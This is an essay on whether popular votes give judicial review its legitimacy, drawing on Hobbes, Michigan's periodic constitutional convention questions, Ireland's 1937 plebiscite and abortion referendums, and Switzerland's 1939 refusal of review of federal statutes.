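Jefferson's problem looks different if what matters is whether the people can act now, not whether they have kept quiet. The historian Richard Tuck found an early account of this idea in Thomas Hobbes and named his book *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) after Hobbes's image. According to Grewal and Purdy's review of the book, Hobbes observed in *On the Citizen* (1642) that a king does not lose his kingdom by falling asleep. His ministers run it on the orders he gave beforehand, and he is still king when he wakes.

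Hobbes applied the comparison to a whole people. Suppose they appoint a monarch for life but arrange to meet again when he dies and choose another. Until then, he uses power that belongs to them, and they remain sovereign even though they take no part in government. They keep this position by having a definite time and place to meet, or some other settled way of coming together. If they hand over their whole right and keep no power to meet, they are like a sleeping sovereign who cannot wake, whom Hobbes compared to a dead man. They are then no longer a people in his sense, only a crowd of the monarch's subjects.

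Most writers before the late eighteenth century thought that democracy was impossible in a large country, because citizens had to work and could not sit in an assembly all year as the Athenians had. Hobbes's distinction between holding power and exercising it suggested that citizens could make the fundamental law themselves and leave daily government to others. In 1778 Massachusetts put a draft constitution to a popular vote, which Grewal and Purdy call the first constitutional plebiscite in world history, and the other American states gradually adopted the practice.

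Grewal and Purdy argue that a constitution adopted in this way draws its authority both from the people having written it and from the consent of those now living under it. They accept that this consent can be silent, provided the living could refuse. They object that Article V has made refusal nearly impossible, leaving the American sovereign "hardly able to stir". A citizen can live with the inherited constitution gladly or grudgingly, but she cannot meaningfully renew something she has no real chance to reject.

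Grewal and Purdy also point out that the people have almost never taken part directly in amending the Constitution. State conventions approved the repeal of Prohibition in 1933, but state legislatures ratified all the other amendments. On the strict eighteenth-century view, a government that changes its own constitution usurps a power that belongs to the people. Grewal and Purdy concede that this matters less now that voters elect all the legislators, but their argument about how hard the Constitution is to amend does not depend on it. Congress proposed the latest amendment, which delays any change in congressional pay until after an election, in 1789, and it did not take effect until 1992.

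"Hardly able to stir" may still be too strong for American history as a whole, since amendments ended slavery and gave women the vote, far larger changes than most sleeping sovereigns manage. But the claim is plausible for disputes like the one over the speech law, where the country is closely divided and neither side can win three-quarters of the states. Judges then decide what the old words mean. Some look for what the words meant to the founders and others for what they should mean today, and both groups say they are following the people. Grewal and Purdy think either claim would be credible if the people could easily correct a mistake. Since they cannot, the outcome depends on who appoints the judges and which of them are in the majority.

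Under Hobbes's test, the man born later would therefore do better to ask whether he and his fellow citizens have a usable way to take back the power that earlier citizens gave the court than to ask whether he has consented. If they do, premise 4 becomes much easier to defend. But in Hobbes's own example, a people that assembles only to choose a new king is sovereign, even though its members may go thirty years without any say in their laws. Similarly, a usable power to reassemble would make the court's authority the citizens' own in some sense, but it would not make their judgment count equally when the court rules on the speech law.

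### A question that returns every sixteen years

Fourteen American states must ask their voters at fixed intervals, usually ten or twenty years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. This arrangement resembles Hobbes's appointed meeting. Nobody has to collect signatures, and the legislature cannot keep the question off the ballot.

Michigan voters decide every sixteen years whether to call a constitutional convention. An interviewee in *MI voters to decide if it's time for a constitutional convention* (2026), a report by the Detroit radio station WDET, said the idea was that a serious fault in the structure of government would take some years to appear, and that after sixteen years voters could judge whether the system was working. The interval is slightly shorter than Jefferson's, but Michigan's constitution continues unless voters choose to revise it, whereas his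 would have expired unless renewed.

Lupher explains in *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026* that after a Yes vote in November 2026, voters would have elected 148 delegates, one for each seat in the state legislature, following a special primary. The convention would have met in 2027 to draft a new constitution. According to WCMU (2026), a public radio station at Central Michigan University, the draft would then have gone back to the voters. If they had rejected it, the old constitution would have stayed in force, so the process would not have created the gap in government that worried Madison.

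The result of a yes-or-no vote can depend on how blank ballots are counted. Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)* records that before 1960 a convention needed the support of a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including those who skipped the question. Leaving it blank was therefore in effect a vote against a convention. If 1,000 people voted in the election, with 450 voting Yes, 350 voting No and 200 leaving the question blank, the proposal would have failed under the old rule with 45 percent of all voters, but would pass under the present rule with 56 percent of those who answered.

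Michigan's voters approved a convention in 1961 and adopted the constitution it drafted in 1963. They have since refused to call another, in 1978, 1994, 2010 and 2026. Dailey (2026), in *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, reports that No had 75.5 percent when the Associated Press called the result on election night, with 15 percent of the votes counted. Rhode Island's voters also rejected a convention in 2024, by 287,906 votes to 173,459, or 62.4 percent to 37.6, according to the official results in *2024 General Election* (2024). In New York in 2017, about 83 percent of those who answered the question voted No.

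### Consent or caution

These votes are much better evidence of consent than silence is. Each Michigan voter had one equal vote, a bare majority would have been enough, and the question came up whether or not politicians wanted it to. The voters had a real opportunity, by Grewal and Purdy's standard, to start replacing their constitution, and they kept it. One could naturally conclude that they renewed their consent.

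Groups that disagree about what Michigan's constitution should contain all opposed a convention as a bad way to change it. They included Planned Parenthood of Michigan, which supports abortion rights, and Right to Life of Michigan, which opposes abortion. House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, reports that the coalition, which also included labour and business groups, spent nearly $3 million. It warned that a convention would waste money and that special interests might use it to rewrite the document, perhaps overturning the protection for abortion that voters had added in 2022. Right to Life can hardly have wanted to preserve that protection, but it still opposed the convention.

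A voter can rationally vote No on calling a convention without being content with the constitution. Suppose she dislikes its clause on abortion. She thinks a convention is equally likely to produce a draft she would value at +10 relative to the present text or one she would value at −15, and she expects the public to approve either. Her expected loss is 2.5, so she votes No. Someone with the opposite view of abortion may do the same calculation and also vote No. If everybody reasoned like this, voters would unanimously keep the constitution even though nobody liked the clause.

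This fear is less straightforward because voters can reject the draft. The voter in the example can be harmed only if a majority of her fellow citizens approve a text she dislikes. They might do so because the draft combines one bad clause with several popular ones, or because a well-funded campaign misleads them, but they might also simply disagree with her. In that case, she fears an ordinary majority and votes No to keep some matters beyond its control. That is a respectable reason to want entrenched rights, but an odd basis for saying that the constitution rests on the majority's continuing will.

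Strategy probably plays a part too. Hope (2023), in *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*, notes that parties and interest groups may change their position on the question depending on who holds power. A group that expects its rivals to control the convention will want to wait sixteen years, whatever it thinks of the present text. One interviewee told WDET that caution may also explain some of the refusals.

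A better argument for reading Michigan's result as consent is that the state's voters can amend their constitution one provision at a time, by petition and majority vote, which is how they added the right to abortion. On the day they refused a convention, they also approved an initiative to ban campaign spending by regulated utilities and large government contractors. Someone who wanted a particular change did not have to reopen the whole constitution to get it, so it is fairer to assume that most No voters could accept the rest. The inference is weaker in New York and Rhode Island, where voters cannot propose amendments and have to wait for the legislature to do so. A convention is their main way around legislators who like things as they are.

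Michigan's record is also some evidence about Madison's fears. Repeatedly asking voters whether to call a convention has not left the state without a government or obviously weakened its constitution, which has outlasted four such votes. The 2026 vote also did not set the usual factions against each other, since many of them campaigned on the same side. But Madison was worried about regular *revision*, and Michigan has had none since 1963. The votes show that asking the question is safe, but not what would happen if voters often said yes.

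None of these votes was specifically about judges. Michigan voters were asked about a general revision of the state constitution, and they could answer without considering who should have the last word on disputed rights. A new state constitution could have changed the powers of Michigan's courts, but not the US Supreme Court's power to strike down Michigan's laws under the federal constitution, on which no American has ever had a regular vote.

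For someone born after 1963, the state's question is still an improvement on Article V. She does not have to treat her grandparents' approval as her own, because the state has asked her too. The timing is uneven, since someone who turned 18 just after the 2010 vote had to wait until she was 34 for the next one. If she voted Yes in 2026, she now has a different complaint, because, like the No voter in the imagined republic, she had an equal vote and lost. On Barnett's view the result does not bind her, because a majority cannot consent for those who refuse. Wurman infers that even ratifying the whole US Constitution again, word for word, would give dissenters no better reason to obey it. Waldron cannot go that far, because he thinks that a citizen who loses a fair majority vote has had the respect she was owed, at least on the question she voted on.

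That last condition suggests how a re-ratification vote would have to work to answer the man born later. The imagined republic could ask its citizens every sixteen years whether the court should keep the final say on rights or the legislature should take it over. Both alternatives would be familiar, a simple majority would decide, and blank ballots would not count for either side. If his side won, the legislature could restore the speech law. If 55 percent voted to keep the court, he could no longer say that dead people had chosen it for him, and his complaint would be the same as the No voter's.

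Such a vote would also reduce the independence that the court's defenders value. The man facing prison for racist speech could rely on the court's protection only until a majority chose to remove it, and judges who expected a vote the following year might hesitate to make an unpopular ruling in his favour.

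## Ireland since 1937: express approval, a large minority against, and amendment by referendum

Irish voters approved judicial review far more plainly than the American ratifiers did, although they have never been asked about their courts at regular intervals. In 1937 they adopted a constitution that expressly lets judges void statutes, and a simple majority of voters can amend it. The ratification argument is therefore more likely to succeed in Ireland than in the United States.

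### What voters approved

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, consists of the President, an elected lower house called the Dáil and a senate called the Seanad. Article 15.4 of the *Constitution of Ireland* (Irish Statute Book, 2020) forbids the Oireachtas from enacting any law that conflicts with the constitution, and makes such a law invalid to the extent of the conflict. Article 34 gives the High Court power to decide whether a law is valid and makes the Supreme Court's decision "final and conclusive".

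A voter who read the draft in 1937 could also see which promises the judges would not enforce. Article 45 lists principles of social policy, such as a right to an adequate livelihood, and keeps them out of the courts. The Supreme Court judge Hogan (2026) recounts in *John Kelly And The Past, The Present and The Future* that the drafters added this article late, largely because officials in the departments of finance and justice foresaw what judges might do. In 1947 another judge inferred that if the drafters had wanted to keep the fundamental rights out of court too, they would have said so.

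Premise 3 of the ratification argument, that what the people approved included strong review, is therefore true of Ireland. It is less certain how far voters expected this power to reach. Eamon de Valera, the head of government who sponsored the constitution, told a visitor in 1947 that if he were starting again he would leave out the protection of property rights. Many people who had voted for his draft may have had second thoughts too.

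The vote took place on 1 July 1937, the same day as a general election. According to referendum.ie's *Plebiscite (Draft Constitution) Bill, 1937*, 685,105 people voted for the draft and 526,945 against, so 56.5 percent of valid votes were in favour. Turnout was 75.8 percent. Women voted on the same terms as men, and there was no property requirement. An example of the third complainant, who had no vote, is therefore harder to find than in the United States, though she might have been a twenty-year-old, since the voting age was 21.

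The Yes majority among valid votes amounted to only 38.6 percent of the registered electorate, and about one ballot in ten was invalid. Voters also had to accept or reject the whole text, including its articles on religion, the presidency and a woman's "life within the home". Eisgruber treats "voter" as a political office with its own limits, because a voter picks from options that other people have framed and cannot attach reasons or conditions. Nobody could vote for the constitution and against Article 34, so the result does not show how many people wanted or opposed judicial review.

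### A reasonable No

Some of the half million No voters may have objected to judicial review itself, and they had respectable grounds. Ireland's previous constitution, of 1922, also let courts void statutes, but it allowed the Oireachtas to amend the constitution by ordinary legislation for eight years. Hickey's *Revisiting Ryan v Lennon to make the case against judicial supremacy* describes how legislators used this power. In 1928 they abolished the voters' right to demand a referendum on an amendment. In 1929 they extended the eight-year period to sixteen. In 1931 they wrote into the constitution a military tribunal that could impose the death penalty whenever its members thought it expedient.

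Four detained men challenged the tribunal, and in December 1934 the Supreme Court ruled against them by 2 to 1. Justice Fitzgibbon, in the majority, stressed that people disagree about what natural rights are and warned of "judicial despotism". Chief Justice Kennedy dissented. He thought judges should act as "watchdogs" over the constitution, and that no amendment could override certain principles of natural law, however it was passed.

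A voter in 1937 who had read about the tribunal could reasonably have voted for a court that would stop such things, and one who had read Kennedy's dissent could just as reasonably have feared judges who found limits that no voter had approved. Scholars still disagree. Hickey's article argues that Irish judges should give up the last word and review rights in a way that informs legislators. In a later article, *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, Hickey (2022) supports review but agrees with its critics that anyone designing institutions has to take reasonable disagreement about rights seriously.

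People reasonably disagree about whether to have judicial review, and by Waldron's own standard, a fair majority vote is the right way to settle that disagreement. The No voter took part in such a vote in 1937 and lost, so she has no complaint about that decision.

She may still have a complaint about the rulings that followed. Suppose five people share a house, and three of them vote to let the oldest decide every dispute about noise. The two who lost had an equal say on that question. When the oldest later forbids a party, the decision is his because of the vote, but nobody has counted the others' opinions about the party.

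A defender of review could answer that the No voter is repeating the position that lost. In 1937 she argued that citizens should have an equal say on every disputed right, and most voters disagreed, so if she now demands an equal say on each ruling, she is refusing to accept the result. This is a good answer to someone who proposes to disobey the court. But the No voter can accept that she lost and still deny that the winning arrangement treats her as an equal. If three of the five housemates had voted that only those three could vote in future, the other two would also have lost fairly, but they would obviously no longer be equals.

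Judicial review is a milder case because it does not rank the No voter below the citizens who outvoted her, since they have no vote on the court's rulings either. If the housemates can always withdraw the oldest's authority by three votes to two, he decides only as long as most of them want him to. Irish citizens have something close to this power through amendment by referendum, and it answers more of the No voter's complaint than the 1937 vote does.

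### Voting on how to vote

Critics can also question the vote itself. People who disagree about whether a court or a legislature should decide could hold a referendum, but they may also disagree about whether it should require a simple majority or two-thirds, or whether a specially elected convention should decide instead. A vote on which procedure to use would need its own rule, so at some point people have to use a rule that no earlier vote approved.

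This regress had practical consequences in Ireland, where the choice of voting rule determined the result of the 1937 plebiscite. Under the 1922 constitution, an amendment put to a referendum after the transitional period needed the support of a majority of all registered voters or two-thirds of those who voted. The 1937 draft won 38.6 percent of the register and 56.5 percent of the valid votes, so it would have met neither threshold. These thresholds did not apply because legislators had extended the transitional period, and the Dáil chose a simple majority for the plebiscite.

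In Ireland, judges often decide whether a referendum is fair. In November 1995 the Supreme Court of Ireland (1995) ruled that the government could not spend public money on one side of a referendum campaign. A week later voters approved divorce by less than one percentage point. If the referendum had been about the court's own powers, the judges would have been ruling on the fairness of a vote in which they had a stake.

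A simple majority vote is probably the best place to stop the regress, because it treats everyone equally at the first step. A No voter who wanted a two-thirds rule in 1937 would need a reason for giving her side extra weight, other than her belief that the draft was bad. One possible reason is that constitutions are hard to undo, so people should be especially sure before they adopt one. This reason is weaker in Ireland than elsewhere, because under Article 47 a simple majority can also amend the constitution.

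Eisgruber denies that majority rule is a neutral starting point. People disagree about what equal respect requires, and he considers unrestricted majority rule one of the competing answers, and an unpopular one. He reports that Waldron conceded this in a reply to Dworkin, and concluded that people choosing among procedures are in a "legitimacy-free zone" where they must settle for what they can get away with. Eisgruber thinks this is too pessimistic, because people can still argue that one procedure is best even if none is neutral.

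He is right that they can. But a defence based on a court's merits makes the vote nearly irrelevant, as Freeman's and Kis's did. A defender who wants the vote to matter has to rely on the fact that it counted everyone's judgment equally. The No voter can then ask why it was essential to count her judgment equally in 1937 but not in any dispute about rights since.

The defender can reply that ignoring the Yes voters' choice would disrespect *them*. As Waldron grants, this entitles the Yes voters to their court, but it does not give No voters an equal say on the questions the court decides.

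### A right that was not on the list

A person who voted Yes approved the court's power of review and is then bound by how the court reads the text. Article 40.3.1 commits the state to defend "the personal rights of the citizen". Article 40.3.2 adds that the state shall "in particular" protect the "life, person, good name, and property rights of every citizen". In 1963 Gladys Ryan asked the High Court to strike down a law that required health authorities to fluoridate the water supply. *Irish Law On Fluoride*, a press report in Papers Past, describes her as a 34-year-old housewife from near Dublin. She claimed that the law violated her right to bodily integrity, which the constitution does not mention.

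In *Ryan v Attorney General*, reported in 1965, Justice Kenny held that Ryan had this right. He argued that the words "in particular" introduced examples of a wider guarantee. The examples included rights connected with life and good name, which Article 40 specified nowhere else, so the guarantee had to cover unspecified rights. An Irish-language article, *Teoiric Na Gceart Neamhshonraithe*, quotes his view that these rights result from "the Christian and democratic nature of the state". Ryan still lost, because Kenny found that fluoridation did not violate her right. The Supreme Court agreed with him on both points.

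Philosophical Disquisitions' *Does the Irish constitution imply the existence of unenumerated rights?* (2014) sets out a rebuttal by the philosopher Gerard Casey. If someone describes John as attractive and mentions in particular his friendly disposition and generous spirit, listeners may assume that he has other attractions, but the speaker could add that he has none without contradicting herself. "In particular" therefore allows for unlisted rights without proving that there are any. Casey also thinks Kenny misread the list. The list protects citizens' life, person, good name and property rights, but describes only the last as rights. The Irish text, which prevails over the English if they conflict, supports him, because it joins the word for "rights" to the word for "property".

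Hogan's simpler criticism is that Kenny did not need an unlisted right, because the constitution already protects the "person" and it is hard to see how that differs from bodily integrity. If Hogan is correct, the Yes voter's complaint about *Ryan* is weak, because he had approved something very like the right in that case.

He has a better complaint about the Supreme Court of Ireland's *McGee v. Attorney General* (1974). Four of the five judges held that a ban on importing contraceptives was no longer in force, and three of them relied on an unlisted right to privacy in marriage. The Oireachtas had passed the ban in 1935. Someone who supported it and voted for the constitution two years later had little reason to think he was voting to abolish it. A defender of the ruling could point to Article 50, under which existing laws survived only if they were consistent with the new constitution,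 but this voter presumably thought the ban was consistent with it.

The judges in *McGee* considered an American case, *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), about a similar ban. University of Galway's *Annual Distinguished Lecture 2020* (2020) describes Justice Stewart's dissent in that case. He called the ban "uncommonly silly" but thought it valid because he could find no constitutional provision that it violated. Similarly, an Irish Yes voter might be glad to see the ban go and still deny that he had ever voted for a constitution that forbade it.

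Justice Walsh wrote in *McGee* that judges must identify such rights "as best they can from their training and their experience". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the judges were only carrying out the voters' decision. Yes voters had approved the phrase "personal rights", but its meaning also came to be disputed.

Irish judges have since become more cautious. In 2020 Chief Justice Clarke wrote that he preferred to speak of "derived rights", which must have a root in the text or structure of the constitution and cannot come from judges "looking into their hearts". In *Doe v Garda Commissioner* (2025), the judges debated whether the preamble's reference to the dignity of the individual creates a right or only expresses a value. Hogan remarks that a generation ago judges would probably have readily recognised a right to dignity. This caution helps the Yes voter, because judges now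 have to connect a new right to words he approved. But Clarke also allowed them to derive rights from "a combination of rights, values and structure", which still allows many rulings that the Yes voter did not expect.

### Abortion, 1983–2018

An Irish voter who dislikes a ruling may get the chance to vote on it, unlike the Yes voter in the imagined republic. *McGee* led opponents of abortion to fear that Irish judges would extend the right to privacy as the US Supreme Court had done in 1973. They campaigned for an amendment to prevent this, and in September 1983 voters approved it by about two to one. legalblog.ie's *Unborn Rights Background* quotes the new clause, in which the state acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn", with "due regard to the equal right to life of the mother".

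In February 1992 the attorney general obtained a court order to stop a fourteen-year-old girl from travelling to England for an abortion. She had become pregnant through rape and was suicidal. The Supreme Court lifted the order in what became known as the X case. It held, by 4 to 1, that the amendment permitted abortion when there was a real and substantial risk to the mother's life, including from suicide. Many people who had voted Yes in 1983 believed they had ruled this out.

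The government put three amendments to the voters that November. Voters approved one protecting the freedom to travel abroad for an abortion and another allowing information about abortion services abroad. They rejected the third, which would have excluded the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion, by 65 percent to 35. The government tried again to exclude that ground in 2002, and voters rejected the proposal by less than one percentage point.

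A 1983 Yes voter who disliked the ruling therefore cannot say that four judges had the last word, because his fellow citizens could have reversed them by a simple majority and twice did not. But some opponents of abortion also voted No in 1992, because the proposal would have accepted abortion when the mother's life was in physical danger. The No votes, like those on a Michigan convention, came from people who disagreed with one another, so they are poor evidence that most voters agreed with the judges. Still, every voter had an equal chance to influence the outcome.

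When the Oireachtas passed a Bill in 1995 to implement the amendment on information, lawyers argued that the amendment itself violated natural rights that no vote could remove. As Hickey recounts, the Supreme Court rejected this argument and emphasised popular sovereignty. If the Court had followed Kennedy's dissent of 1934, a citizen who lost in court could not have had the ruling overturned by referendum, however many other citizens agreed with her.

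In May 2018, after a citizens' assembly had recommended change, voters repealed the 1983 amendment by another majority of about two to one. The new clause provides only that the law may regulate the termination of pregnancy, so the legislature can again decide by ordinary law much of what voters took from it in 1983. If the imagined republic had Ireland's amendment rule, its legislature could put the speech law to a referendum, and the 60 percent who support the law would prevail over the five judges.

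### Who puts the question

Voters could not start any of these referendums, because under Article 46 every amendment begins as a Bill in the Dáil and goes to the people only after it has passed through both houses. A woman who turned eighteen just after the 1983 referendum was 52 before she could vote on whether to keep the amendment. The votes in between were about its exceptions and its effects on travel and information.

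Until 1928, the old constitution let one-twentieth of registered voters force a referendum on certain Bills by petition. Article 27 of the present constitution, which Legislationline's *Constitution of Ireland* reproduces, lets only legislators petition for a vote on an ordinary Bill, and only after the Dáil has overridden the Seanad.

How much this matters depends on what the legislators want. If the court strikes down a law that the Dáil majority strongly supports, that majority can propose an amendment to save it. The citizen who supports the law then has allies who can call a vote. She is worse off when a ruling suits the legislators, or when they would rather avoid the subject. After the X case, the Oireachtas took 21 years to pass a law setting out when a doctor could perform the abortions that the ruling allowed.

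People who voted No in 1937 especially depend on legislators, because an amendment must pass both houses before it goes to a referendum. Voters have since approved lower pay for judges and a new Court of Appeal, but no government has asked them whether judges should keep the power to void statutes. A 2001 bill would have changed the procedure for removing judges, but it never went to a referendum because the houses did not pass it, according to the list of amendments published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

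Irish courts have found laws unconstitutional well over 110 times. In his March 2026 lecture, Hogan asked who would be willing to give up judicial review if Ireland wrote a new constitution, and he plainly expected the answer to be nobody. He also predicted that the present constitution would reach its centenary in 2037 in much the same form. This is a judge's impression of what people would choose, and it may well be right, but the claim that they have chosen judicial review still depends on the 1937 vote, in which nobody now under 110 could have taken part. Anyone younger can object that the Dáil has never given them an equal vote on this question, although it could do so with a single Bill.

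### Does a referendum stand above a statute?

Both the amendment rule and the ratification argument seem to depend on a referendum having more authority than an ordinary Act. Trueblood (2018), in *The Uses and Abuses of Referendums*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that it does not. She regards referendums, including those on constitutions, as democratic processes like any other. In her view, they give representatives more specific directions than elections do, but they are not a higher level of politics at which "The People" act directly. She is arguing against the two-track theory of democracy that Ackerman defends.

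The view she opposes has a long history. Trueblood (2024), in *Referendums as Representative Democracy*, traces one version to John Locke, who argued that legislators hold power on trust from the people and so cannot transfer it to anyone else; only the people can. Irish law comes close to this view. The Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) upheld a challenge by a citizen, Raymond Crotty, and prevented the government from ratifying a European treaty until voters had amended the constitution.

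Trueblood does not object to such referendums, and good reasons for one might include getting a decision right before entrenching it deeply. But she objects to the claim that some decisions belong to the voters *instead of* their representatives, since in practice the two always decide together. In Ireland, for example, the Dáil framed each question about abortion, and the Oireachtas still had to write the law after the 2018 repeal.

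If Trueblood is right, the No voter has a strong reply to anyone who tells her that the people have spoken. The vote of 1937 was one democratic decision among many, and a statute the court strikes down today is a much more recent one. Judges cannot justify preferring the older decision by claiming that it came from a higher source.

Her argument is weaker against a more modest defence of the court. An ordinary democratic decision stands until someone reverses it. The 1937 vote can support judicial review in the same way if later citizens, like Hobbes's sleeping sovereign, have a practical way to take the power back.

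There is another reason to reserve some questions for the voters, which holds even if a referendum has no special dignity. When legislators decide how far their own power extends, as the Irish legislators of 1928 and 1929 did, they have a conflict of interest. A requirement to ask the voters would have stopped them from extending it alone. Judges have the same conflict when they decide how much power judges should have, so that question should go to the voters too. Under Article 46, however, the voters can decide it only if the legislators choose to put it to them.

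## Switzerland and Israel: voters who refused review and voters who were never asked

Irish voters can reconsider their judges' powers only if the Dáil asks them to, but Swiss voters can raise such a question themselves by petition. They did so in the 1930s, and in 1939 they refused to let judges review federal laws. Israelis have never voted on the matter, yet their Supreme Court strikes down statutes. Both cases test the ratification argument. If a Yes vote gives judges authority over legislation, a No vote should count against that authority, and judges in a country that never voted should lack some authority that Irish judges have.

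### Laws that Swiss judges must apply

Article 190 of the Swiss constitution (1999) requires courts to "apply the federal acts and international law", so they must apply a federal statute even if it violates the constitution. As legalanthology.ch's *The Refusal of Constitutional Review of Federal Legislation in Switzerland* explains, the Federal Supreme Court reads statutes to fit the constitution where their wording allows it, and it may point out a violation and ask parliament to correct it.

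Laws made by the 26 cantons have no such protection, and the court can strike them down. Kölz (2004), in *Die Versuche der Einführung einer Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit gegenüber Bundesakten*, writes that the framers of the 1874 constitution deliberately allowed constitutional complaints against the cantons alone. Langer (2022), in *Supreme Court*, quotes a federal minister of the period who did not want the judiciary to set itself above the legislature.

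The 1874 constitution also let citizens demand a referendum on a new federal statute, which now requires 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Swiss legislators could therefore object that a court that voided a federal statute might be overruling the voters as well as their representatives. Few other countries' legislators could object to review on this ground.

### The vote of 1939

The petition for review came out of the Depression. *Angst vor der «Richterregierung»* (Rielle 2010) describes how the federal authorities issued more and more emergency economic measures as "urgent" decrees, which citizens could not challenge by referendum. Some of these cut into constitutional rights, and the government defended even deliberate violations as necessary to preserve the state. In June 1936 a committee mostly of lawyers submitted an initiative with 58,690 valid signatures. It would have let the Federal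 Supreme Court hear complaints that federal legislation violated citizens' constitutional rights.

The proposal was milder than strong review usually is. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über das Volksbegehren für die Erweiterung der Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit* (1938) reproduces its text, which would have kept the court bound by treaties and by every federal law or decree that voters had accepted at the polls. Judges could have overruled parliament on any other statute, including one that nobody had challenged by referendum, so the drafters did not count the lack of a challenge as popular approval.

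Opponents called the proposal "government by judges" and warned that parties would fight over judicial appointments and that lawsuits would delay urgent measures in a crisis. Rielle notes that they also had less principled motives. The governing parties wanted to continue their economic policy without judicial control, and the Social Democrats planned to attack the urgent decrees through their own initiatives. All the leading parties recommended a No.

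On 22 January 1939, Swiss voters rejected the proposal by 347,340 votes to 141,323, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 129* (1939). The No share was 71.1 percent, and every canton voted against, Geneva by only 23 votes. On the same day, voters approved a measure to limit parliament's use of urgent decrees by more than two to one. Many of them evidently agreed with the lawyers about the problem but preferred a political remedy.

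This refusal has some of the same weaknesses as the approvals elsewhere. The No votes came from about 28 percent of registered voters, all of whom were men. Oesch, in *Constitutional Law*, notes that women gained full political rights in federal matters only in 1971. If the exclusion of women weakens the claim that Americans approved their constitution, it also weakens the claim that the Swiss people refused judicial review.

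### What voters and parliament have decided since

In April 1999 the Swiss approved a new constitution that kept the exemption of federal statutes from review. Oesch reports that 59 percent of voters approved it, with majorities in twelve cantons and two half-cantons. The main aim was to update the text without changing its substance, and voters had to accept or reject it as a whole, as in Ireland in 1937. The result is therefore weak evidence of what they thought about review.

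Parliament had come close to offering voters a choice on judicial review of federal statutes. The Council of States, which represents the cantons, backed such review twice in 1998 (Swiss National Council debate, 1999). The National Council, the larger chamber, refused, and the chambers dropped the idea from a wider reform of the courts. Voters approved the rest of the reform in March 2000 by 1,610,107 to 254,355 (Swiss Federal Council, *Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung*, 2000).

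A decade later the two chambers had swapped positions. The Swiss National Council voted 94 to 86 for a bill that would have deleted Article 190 (*Abstimmungsprotokoll*, 2011). In June 2012 the Council of States voted 27 to 17 not to take up the bill, and in December the National Council accepted that refusal by 101 to 68 (Bühlmann, Hirter and colleagues, *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, 2025). If both chambers had passed the bill, the change would have gone to a compulsory referendum, so Parliament's refusal kept the question from the voters. The legislators had the same kind of conflict of interest as the Irish legislators who extended their own power in 1929, because they were deciding whether judges should check their work.

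Later attempts also failed. In 2016 the National Council rejected, by 143 to 39, a narrower plan to let cantons challenge federal laws that invaded their powers. In September 2022 the Council of States rejected two motions for full review by 29 to 15. One member, Carlo Sommaruga, said he had changed his mind over the previous decade, partly because of the example of the United States. Langer, a law professor in Zurich who wrote in support of the decision a few weeks later, used the same example. The US Supreme Court had found a right to abortion in the constitution in 1973 and denied it in 2022, although the relevant text had not changed.

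Swiss citizens can bypass parliament and propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures in eighteen months. The amendment passes if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve. No initiative to extend review to federal statutes has reached the ballot since 1939. This is better evidence of tacit consent than Americans' failure to amend their constitution, because any large Swiss party or association could force a vote. It is still imperfect evidence, because requiring a majority of cantons favours the status quo.

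### Is a No the mirror image of a Yes?

If Swiss judges had started to void federal statutes in 1940, every citizen, including those who had voted Yes the year before, could have complained that the judges had seized a power the people had just refused them. An Irish citizen who loses in court has no such complaint. A vote therefore matters, and the Swiss case supports the first premise of the ratification argument, that the people may decide their form of government.

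The comparison also shows how limited the difference is. If judges in both countries voided a law against stirring up racial hatred, a Swiss supporter of the law would have two complaints. The first is that nobody gave the judges this power, and the second, which is the equal-respect objection, is that her opinion about the law counts for less than theirs. An Irish supporter would have only the second. If refusing the power adds the first complaint without changing the second, then approving it removes the first without changing the second.

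A vote to refuse review also affects the losing side differently from a vote to adopt it. Someone who voted for review in 1939 and lost still had the same influence as every other voter over later statutes, and he could sign a petition to raise the question again. The No voter in the imagined republic loses part of her influence over disputed rights for as long as the court keeps its power. A majority that refuses to delegate power doesn't reduce the minority's future influence, so it has less to justify than a majority that delegates.

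Defenders of review will answer that an equal vote does little to protect unpopular minorities, and nothing to protect people who cannot vote. Swiss men refused women the federal vote in 1959, by about two to one. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men voted as late as April 1990 against letting women vote in cantonal matters. That November the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the canton's women must have the vote. Waldron's objection has little force against a ruling like this, because the judges were giving citizens an equal say. But they could rule this way only because they were reviewing a canton's rules. Article 190 would have stopped them if a federal statute had excluded women.

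### Review by way of a treaty

Article 190 binds judges to both federal statutes and international law but does not settle which prevails when they conflict. Switzerland joined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974. According to legalanthology.ch's *The Scope and Limitations of Constitutional Review of Laws in Switzerland*, the Federal Supreme Court has more recently given international law that protects human rights precedence over federal law. Swiss judges can therefore refuse to apply a federal statute that violates the Convention, but they must apply one that violates only the Swiss constitution. Bühlmann and colleagues report that supporters of the 2022 motions found this contrast offensive.

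This kind of review leaves out some constitutional rights, such as economic freedom, which the Swiss constitution guarantees and the Convention does not. The lawyers of 1936 worried mainly about economic decrees, so courts probably still could not review much of what they wanted to challenge.

Swiss voters rejected judicial review of federal laws in 1939, but parliament later introduced a form of it by approving the European Convention on Human Rights without a referendum. If popular ratification matters as much as the argument requires, the Convention should have a much weaker claim on Swiss citizens than the Irish constitution has on the Irish.

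In one case, that review limited a real law against racial hatred. Swiss voters approved the law, which punishes genocide denial among other things, in a referendum in September 1994, with about 55 percent in favour. Swiss courts convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek under it for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 10 votes to 7, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The law stayed in force, but Swiss courts can no longer apply it as widely. A citizen who voted for it has a better complaint than anyone in the imagined republic, because she had a direct vote on the law but none on the Convention the Court used to limit it.

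Three years later, Swiss voters had a chance to reject this arrangement. The right-wing Swiss People's Party launched a "self-determination initiative" against "foreign judges". It would have put the constitution above most international law and rewritten Article 190 so that a treaty bound the courts only if citizens had been able to demand a referendum on it. The Convention would not have met that condition. In November 2018, about two-thirds of voters and every canton rejected the initiative.

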